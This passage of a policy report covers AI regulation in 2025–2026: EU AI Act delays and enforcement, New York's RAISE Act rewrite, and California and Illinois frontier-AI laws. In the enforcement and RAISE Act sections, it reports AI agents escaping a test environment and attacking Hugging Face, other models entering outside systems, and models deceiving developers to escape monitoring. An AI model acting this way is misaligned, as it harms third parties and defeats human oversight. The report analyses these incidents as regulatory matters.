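On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, more than 40 chief executives signed a letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, due that August, and the duties on high-risk systems, due a year later. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML.

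The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American venture firm General Catalyst, organised the letter. The firm had led Mistral's main funding round in 2024, and zu Fürstenberg had by then become the firm's head of Europe. So an investor with a large stake in Mistral helped organise both the 2023 letter and this one. But most of the companies that signed in 2025 were banks, manufacturers and other users of AI, which had their own concerns.

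Their best argument was about timing. A company can show that a high-risk system complies with the Act by following European technical standards, but the standards bodies were far behind schedule. A manufacturer that redesigned a medical device without the standards might have to redesign it again once they appeared. The code of practice, due by 2 May, was also late, and developers had only 23 days to study it before their duties began.

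The Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that there would be no pause. Developers' duties for general-purpose models began to apply as scheduled on 2 August 2025, and Mistral signed the code despite having asked for a delay. On 19 November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of amendments to the AI Act.

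The initial plan tied the new dates partly to the readiness of standards, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties would have applied.

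In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators said that the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. Both delays were public, so this part of the companies' case was easy to check. Industry also helped write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias Baked In* (2025) found that over half of the 143 members it counted on the European committee that drafts AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. This is not evidence that anyone delayed the work on purpose, but some of the people writing the standards worked for companies that would benefit from a delay.

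The Omnibus gave companies more time because standards were late, but legislators also made changes that will last after the standards are ready. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which products count as high-risk, and exempted machinery from the Act's direct application. They also replaced companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to take measures to support that understanding.

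Although the Omnibus loosened some rules, legislators also used it to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Legislators also clarified when the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a product that a developer builds on its own model.

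The campaign delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, partly because the high-risk rules affect so many industries. Banks, carmakers and hospital suppliers can all explain to national governments how missing standards will cost their businesses money. Only a few companies, most of them American, train the most powerful models. By August 2025 these companies had a code of practice to follow, which made the argument about missing standards much weaker for them.

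### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that it can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

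The Commission has few people to use these powers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. According to Lawfare, Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise models by 2030.

In late August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal questions under the new powers. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure and monitor those models and how they use outside evaluators. The office sent separate questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* warns that the letters, each titled "Simple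 request for information", were less simple than the title suggests, because a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

The first serious test of the rules concerns accidents during the companies' own safety tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Regnier said on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

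It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Specialists thought the exemption applied, but a Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The answer matters beyond this case because, if the exemption applies, the Act would not cover some of the accidents that a safety law is supposed to prevent.

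On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had filed incident reports but that her staff still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, but the requirement comes mainly from the voluntary code. Opponents of regulation often make similar overstatements.

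Virkkunen's complaint shows how much the Commission still relies on what developers choose to report. Pour Demain and other advocacy groups, joined by Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in an open letter to pay for staff who can verify companies' claims about training computation and test results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised the letter for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for AI safety rules. The groups want stricter enforcement, but such checks would also benefit developers who report honestly, because their rivals would find it harder to hide failures.

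On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed the report from Reuters. If the Commission goes ahead, the companies will probably argue that the exemption for testing protects them.

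## New York's RAISE Act: rewriting after the vote

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. Its central rule, similar to one in SB 1047, barred developers from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it in December, and three months later she signed a second bill that replaced almost all of it.

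### How a governor changes a bill that has passed

A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. The legislature often holds a bill for months after passing it, until the governor asks for it. She then has about ten days to decide, during which she can offer to sign it if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it, called a chapter amendment, in the next session. If they agree, she signs the original text unchanged and records the agreement in a memorandum.

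The governor's bargaining power comes from the threat of a veto. Both votes on the RAISE Act exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, a margin SB 1047 never had in California's Assembly. But New York's legislators rarely override a governor, and many who vote for a bill would not vote to override her veto of it.

The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on 9 December, 180 days after passing it, as Open States records. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that she sent back a marked-up copy the same day, with the whole bill crossed out and replaced by text close to California's SB 53. According to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), legislators understood this as a final offer and would not accept a straight copy of SB 53, so a veto looked likely.

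They reached a compromise by 19 December, when Hochul signed the original bill "on the basis of this agreement", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

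The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, but BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the legislature did not send her the amendments until 20 March. On paper, the stricter original appears to have been in force for eight days.

### What the amendments changed

The middle column below describes the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed and Hochul signed. The right column describes the amending bill, also published by the Senate.

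| | Passed 12 June 2025, signed unchanged 19 December | As amended, 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish a safety protocol, adopt appropriate safeguards, and keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | Publish and follow a safety plan on ten topics, report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
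| Bar on dangerous releases | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcing office | Attorney general, who receives incident reports along with the state's homeland security division | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services that receives reports and makes rules |
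| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The 72-hour deadline was one of the sponsors' main successes, because Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. But the amendments narrowed what developers must report. Under the original act, they had to report a theft of model weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures 100 people. Under the amended act, they must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning is of little use.

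San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the rewrite, slightly overstated the change when it concluded that companies would now have to report only after people had been hurt or had suffered enormous losses. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so if the amended act had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company in this way. The original definition, which included models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, fits the attack more easily.

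### Who asked for what

Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the campaign against SB 1047, wanted the RAISE Act vetoed. It worked partly through the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture firms that circulated a memo against the bill before the June vote, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Y Combinator also backed the lobbying for a veto, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported.

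State filings give a partial idea of the cost. By October 2025 the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and had spent over $100,000 on digital advertising, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The contracts covered AI regulation across the state, so only some of that money went towards fighting this bill. Bores told Transformer that about a year earlier he had given an early draft to the companies the bill would cover, and that some had replied in detail. He said that Californian venture firms had declined to suggest edits and then paid for the campaign against the bill.

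The large developers' positions were less clear. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), but that does not show what they asked for. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Gounardes replied that he had written it to exclude them. The $100 million spending test supports his reply. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law after Hochul's deal.

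Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, asked for California's law instead of a veto. Hochul proposed something close to that, but Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that, according to two people who had read her draft, it went further than Tech:NYC had wanted and the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. If they were right, Hochul did not simply adopt the trade group's requests.

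In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Governor Hochul for amendments that it said met the needs of "Little Tech". But start-ups that had not spent $100 million training frontier models were already exempt. The new revenue test mainly helps developers that have raised a lot of money but sell very little, such as Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in Safe Superintelligence, so the firm had a financial reason to like the change, although its coalition had publicly asked for a veto, not a revenue test.

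Supporters also lobbied late, and on 12 December a group of New York parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill as passed. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, published the letter. The parents' grief gave it force, but the bill concerned mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so the American Innovators Network's campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, was right that the law would do little for children's safety.

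### The AI Alliance and its universities

The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, a day after the final text appeared and two days before the vote. It called the bill's duties unworkable for open-weight models, repeating an objection to SB 1047 that the RAISE Act did not fully resolve. The act made developers responsible for other people's misuse only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it, but nobody knew how a court would apply that test to published weights.

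On 23 November, while Hochul was considering the bill, the Alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) estimates from Meta's public advertising library that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. That is about a cent per person, and the total is one that even a small organisation could have afforded.

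The Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Dartmouth and Notre Dame, as well as companies such as Meta, IBM and Intel. Field asked nine member institutions whether they knew about the advertisements. Eight did not respond, and Northeastern University replied but did not comment before the article appeared. In its June letter, the Alliance claimed to represent "academic experts", among others, but it was the only signatory, and the letter named no university. There is no evidence that any university endorsed the campaign or objected to it.

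Alliance membership is therefore a poor measure of academic opinion on the bill. A computer science department may join to share datasets without anyone asking its staff about legislation. Field also lists several universities' partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not name either company as an Alliance member, so those partnerships do not explain the advertisements.

### Whether AI work would have left New York

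The Alliance's letter warned of a "flight of AI developers", and the AI Alliance's campaign page said that in-house laboratories might have to move their research out of the state. The main reason to doubt this is that the act, as the page itself says, applied to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A company that moved its researchers to New Jersey would still have been covered if it offered the model to customers in Manhattan. To avoid the act, it would also have had to give up its customers in New York, the country's third-largest state economy.

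Other claims on the page were also easy to check. It said the act imposed duties on developers who spent more than $5 million on a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's output. The $5 million figure helped determine which models counted as frontier models, but only developers that had spent over $100 million in total had duties. The page also said the act had no exception for research and development. But the act's definition of deployment excluded training, developing and evaluating a model, so the bar on release did not apply to those activities. The page was right that most other internal use counted as deployment.

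Supporters misread the distillation clause too. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook" by dropping the clause, because it would have covered companies like DeepSeek. But DeepSeek put the computing cost of its V3 model's final training run at less than $6 million. Unless the company had spent far more on other frontier models, the original act would not have covered it either.

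The advertisements said the bill would slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York. That figure is the industry's total employment, not an estimate of job losses. According to the Alliance's own page, New York City had only about 40,000 AI-related jobs, and 71% of the city's AI start-ups build applications, which means most would never train a model the act covered.

A more plausible worry was that developers would bar New Yorkers from using their open models. Meta did something similar in its licence for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2, which withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. New York start-ups could have lost useful tools even if no laboratory moved. Nobody published an estimate of how likely this was, and the original act was not in force long enough for anyone to see whether it would happen.

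### The governor's reasons and what the sponsors kept

Hochul wrote in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism was fair for parts of the bill. The original act told developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards and describe "reasonable" protections, while the amended one lists the topics that a safety plan must cover. But vagueness can't explain the 90% cut in penalties or the new coverage test, since the old threshold of $100 million of computing was as specific as the new one of $500 million of revenue.

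The aim of matching California's law explains those changes better. Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, argued that similar laws in the two states would create the national standard that Congress had failed to provide. Companies would also save the cost of preparing two sets of documents. But a second copy of a law adds little protection when the same developers already have to obey the first. Its main benefit is that New York's attorney general can also enforce the rules.

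The sponsors recovered other provisions besides the 72-hour deadline. A developer must report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred. It must also describe in detail how it "handles" risks, whereas California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The new office may be the most valuable gain because it can require further reports and charge large developers for its running costs. Bores said the deal proved that California's law was only "a first step", and Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). But a month later Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view".

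### Bargaining after the votes

Opponents failed to persuade either house in June, but they had until December to persuade Hochul. Five days after the vote, NetChoice asked her for a veto in Hedger (2025), *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. The campaign then focused on one person, as it had in California, but Hochul could have the bill rewritten, an option Newsom lacked. A veto would have angered the bill's supporters, while a rewrite let her sign a law called the RAISE Act and still remove much of what the industry disliked.

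The delay also gave the governor an innocent reason to change the bill, since she could reasonably prefer one standard to two once California had passed SB 53. New York's legislators had voted before it passed, so they could not have decided whether to match it. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, which he signed on 11 December, gave her another reason to want California as an ally.

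The greater loss was that outsiders could no longer check claims about the bill. From June to December anyone could compare a claim about the RAISE Act with its text, and San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the bill. The December negotiations were about a different text, which the public could not read. Reporters relied partly on unnamed sources to describe it, and they made some mistakes. Field wrote on 23 December that Hochul had lengthened the incident deadline, which was true of her proposal but not of the final deal. The sponsors' press release on the day of signing did not mention the agreement to amend the law.

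Legislators had two months to read the amendments before their final vote. They also had an unusual advantage, because the stricter act would have stayed in force if they had done nothing. But they had promised the governor that they would pass the amendments. She decides on all their other bills, and a broken promise would have made her less willing to sign another bill in exchange for later changes. The public vote in March therefore mostly ratified a bargain that a few people had made in December.

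Both sides raised money for Hochul while she was considering the bill. Ron Conway, the investor who had fought SB 1047, and Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, and Bores co-hosted one that raised about $250,000. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's attack on Bores had frightened her. Her spokesperson said donations do not affect government decisions. The amendments moved the law closer to what the industry wanted, but that alone does not meet Carpenter's test for capture.

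## Laws that passed: California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, the California law that Hochul took as her model. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The state Senate's final vote was 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047, so legislators had hardly changed their minds. Any explanation of the veto also has to account for Newsom's decision to sign SB 53.

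### The governor's expert group

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Tino Cuéllar for advice in September 2024. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Several members of their group had opposed SB 1047, including Li, Chayes and senior adviser Joseph Gonzalez, who had expected the bill to end open development. But Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, who had criticized the bill. The group then received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and non-profits.

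*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it disagreed with Representative Lofgren about evidence. She had wanted rules to deal with demonstrated harms. The report argued that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage, and that simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons also count as evidence.

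Bommasani and colleagues compared the AI industry with the oil industry, among others. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should draw on companies' expertise but have outsiders check it, an approach they called "trust but verify". Some commenters objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than oil or tobacco companies did. The group had already said it did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

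The group also thought that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and between its own draft and final report. It cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. That result makes the concern harder to dismiss as speculation, though it does not mean that an amateur with the model could make a weapon.

Bommasani and colleagues relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing what happens once people use their models. The group favoured publishing safety practices and test results, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having third parties assess models. They also supported a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, who can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service for testing a model's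 safety.

The group concluded that a threshold based on training compute should serve at most as a first filter, alongside other measures. Test results and user numbers track risk better than compute does, but they are available only after training or release. The group also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, since DeepSeek had shown that a small company can build an influential model.

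### What entered SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group's draft appeared, and expanded it after the final report. He tailored it to win Newsom's support, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes him thanking the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation".

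| What the expert group favoured | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | Developers must report critical incidents, and the public may |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly covering contractors and breaches of a company's own policy | Special protection only for employees who work on critical risks |
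| Independent assessment | No requirement |
| Safe harbour for outside researchers | None |
| Several kinds of threshold, open to revision | Computation and revenue, with a yearly review |

SB 53 follows the group's advice not to use computation alone, but it also tests for annual revenue above $500 million, the kind of company-size measure the group warned about. Legislators presumably chose this test to spare start-ups, and the group agreed that small-business exemptions suit that aim.

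SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its shutdown requirement. Dropping these provisions also removed most of the technical disputes of 2024, including objections to a "kill switch". The original developer no longer risked a penalty for someone else's changes to its published weights. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from at least $10 million to $1 million.

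An earlier version of SB 53 included a yearly audit requirement, as SB 1047 had. Large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor, with the results going to the attorney general, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). Legislators removed this requirement, as they did with audit requirements in a bill on companion chatbots and another on health software.

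The committee's staff found a possible reason in a letter about a later auditing bill from four trade associations, including CalChamber and TechNet. The associations called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and standards. The objection was reasonable, since an audit by an unqualified firm may give false comfort. But CalChamber and TechNet also opposed SB 53 after its audit requirement was removed, so the shortage of auditors cannot have been their only concern.

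### Who still opposed the bill

Among the large developers, the opposition of 2024 had mostly faded.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said that benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Endorsed it on 8 September |
| OpenAI | Opposed it on 21 August | Asked Newsom in August to accept federal or European commitments instead; gave it a qualified welcome after he signed |
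| Meta | Had objected by mid-August | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Led the campaign against it | Objected after Newsom signed that it regulated how developers build AI |
| Trade associations | Asked for a veto | Chamber of Progress criticised it in July; CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it |

Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) identified Anthropic as the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. Meta's praise came once opposition was pointless, so it is weaker evidence of the company's views than an endorsement in August would have been. OpenAI's spokesperson told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law was a path towards harmonisation with the federal government "if implemented correctly". Meanwhile, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was arguing for one set of national rules instead of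 a patchwork of state ones.

Chamber of Progress asked for standards based on "empirical risk and measurable harm", according to CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI transparency law*. Lofgren had made a similar argument in 2024, but Newsom's own experts had since answered it.

### Illinois adds a compulsory audit

Illinois's SB 315 copied most of SB 53 and restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Developers with revenue above $500 million must have their compliance audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

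An auditor may see any materials it reasonably needs. Its report must explain whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

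The audit's main limitation is that it measures a company against its own safety plan, as *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes clear. If a developer promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then skips one model, the auditor should catch it. But if the developer promises only a brief, easy test and carries it out, the auditor may have nothing to report.

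Even so, this duty was heavier than any in SB 53, and it met less resistance in the legislature. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), a blog that cites NBC News. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Trade groups warned about liability, auditing standards and the effect on open-source work, the news summary site Particle News reported.

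Governor Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported. The three states produce only about a quarter of the country's economic output, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as the AI market. But the exact share matters little if developers sell the same models everywhere, because Illinois auditors would then be examining the work behind models that people use in other places too.

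### The rival bill on liability

In April 2026, before the Illinois Senate had voted on SB 315, OpenAI publicly backed a very different Illinois bill, SB 3444. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced it on 4 February (PPC Land, 2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from civil liability when their models caused or enabled a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would qualify if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

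In practice, this would have removed liability for negligence. If a developer's staff overlooked a warning sign that a careful company would have noticed, and an attacker then used the model to do $1 billion of damage, the victims could ordinarily sue for negligence and might win. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove something worse, for example that the company knew of the danger and ignored it. Since California already required the largest developers to publish safety plans and reports on their models, those developers could probably have qualified for the protection at little extra cost.

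One argument for such a shield is that fear of a ruinous lawsuit might stop even a careful company from releasing a useful model. Anthropic rejected the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). That was an overstatement, because reckless developers would still have been liable.

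The sums help explain how OpenAI could support both Illinois bills. The highest penalty for a single violation of SB 315 is $3 million, or 0.3% of the damage in the example. A company that cared only about its own costs would accept yearly audits in return for protection from the lawsuit. Anthropic would have had the same protection, so its opposition is hard to attribute to its legal exposure. It may have acted on principle, though a reputation for taking safety seriously is also worth money to a company that sells AI to businesses.

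### California's voluntary version

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary assessment scheme for developers, run by California's Government Operations Agency, that turns one of the 2025 expert group's main recommendations into law. It also calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, which holds only if read narrowly, since Illinois had made compliance audits mandatory two months earlier.

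Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill. Other supporters included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and Eticas, which sells audits of algorithms and so stood to gain customers. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53, wanted amendments first. Anthropic endorsed both bills in August, and OpenAI followed hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

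TechNet opposed SB 813, and CalChamber opposed it unless legislators amended it. The July 2026 draft would have put a new seven-member commission in charge of the standards, and CalChamber reasonably doubted that seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

TechNet's case was weaker. It told the committee that California was already negotiating audits "for frontier AI models" in two other bills, so SB 813 might create a second, conflicting system. Those bills were about companion chatbots, as the committee's staff explained in the document that included TechNet's objection. TechNet had also complained, in the trade associations' letter, that AI auditors had no proper standards, and it now opposed a bill to create them. But it told the committee that it wanted national or international bodies to set the standards, which would make the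 two positions compatible.

SB 813 resembles the private certification Ball proposed, but the July draft left out the proposal's main attraction for developers, protection from some lawsuits. The draft let a court consider an audit as evidence without treating it as decisive.

### Did the companies give anything up?

A common criticism of these laws is that large developers accepted rules they already met. This criticism has considerable merit because many companies had published safety frameworks before any state required one, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged. When a company endorses a duty to do what it already does, it has to change little, and its endorsement is weak evidence of whether it would accept a stricter rule.

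Supporters can reply that a company may abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient, while a large developer that breaks its published plan under SB 53 risks a penalty. The developer can still weaken its plan, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. The low scores in the 2024 transparency index suggest that many developers were disclosing less than critics assume. The criticism hardly applies to SB 315, the first US law to make frontier developers open their records to an outside auditor.

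Early experience with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, supports both sides. Anthropic had published a compliance plan in December 2025. In February, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it did not think this model could.

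Outsiders could make the accusation because both the plan and OpenAI's report on the model were public, as the law's drafters wanted. But OpenAI itself wrote the disputed sentence, and only the attorney general can ask a court to interpret it. Outsiders know even less about incident reporting, because the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### Why these bills succeeded

Frightening incidents are the weakest explanation for why these laws passed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after Newsom had signed SB 53 and days after Pritzker signed SB 315. Only California's auditing laws came later. Newsom referred to recent incidents when he signed them, but the state Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before the attack. The incidents may have changed the companies' positions more than the legislators'. There is also no good evidence that the earlier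 laws passed because public opinion shifted, since a poll with wording favorable to the bill had already found strong support for SB 1047 in 2024.

The expert group probably mattered more, at least in California. In 2024 opponents could cite Li against Wiener's bill. By the following summer she had co-led a report that favoured much of what he was proposing, and Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had commissioned. The group's influence was limited, though, since legislators left out the independent assessment and the safe harbour. Illinois could borrow California's text, and with it much of the group's work.

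SB 53's weaker duties are the explanation that best fits Newsom's decisions. He vetoed SB 1047, which included compulsory audits and liability for catastrophic harm, signed SB 53, which had neither, and later signed a voluntary auditing scheme. Division within the industry is the other possible explanation, but the industry was already divided in 2024, when Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 and Anthropic gave it cautious approval. In 2025, however, Meta and OpenAI stopped campaigning for a veto. They may have done so because the duties were mild, so the two explanations are hard to separate in California.

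The Illinois case separates these explanations a little better. SB 315 asked more of developers than SB 53 did and still passed the House unanimously, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour and trade associations objecting, so mild duties cannot fully explain its passage. The objections may have had so little effect because, as Olson argued, trade associations depend on a few large members, which makes it hard for them to fight a bill that companies of that size want to pass. But neither company had to give up much to support the bill, since the audits do not begin until 2028 and will check whether each developer follows a plan that it wrote itself.

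## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

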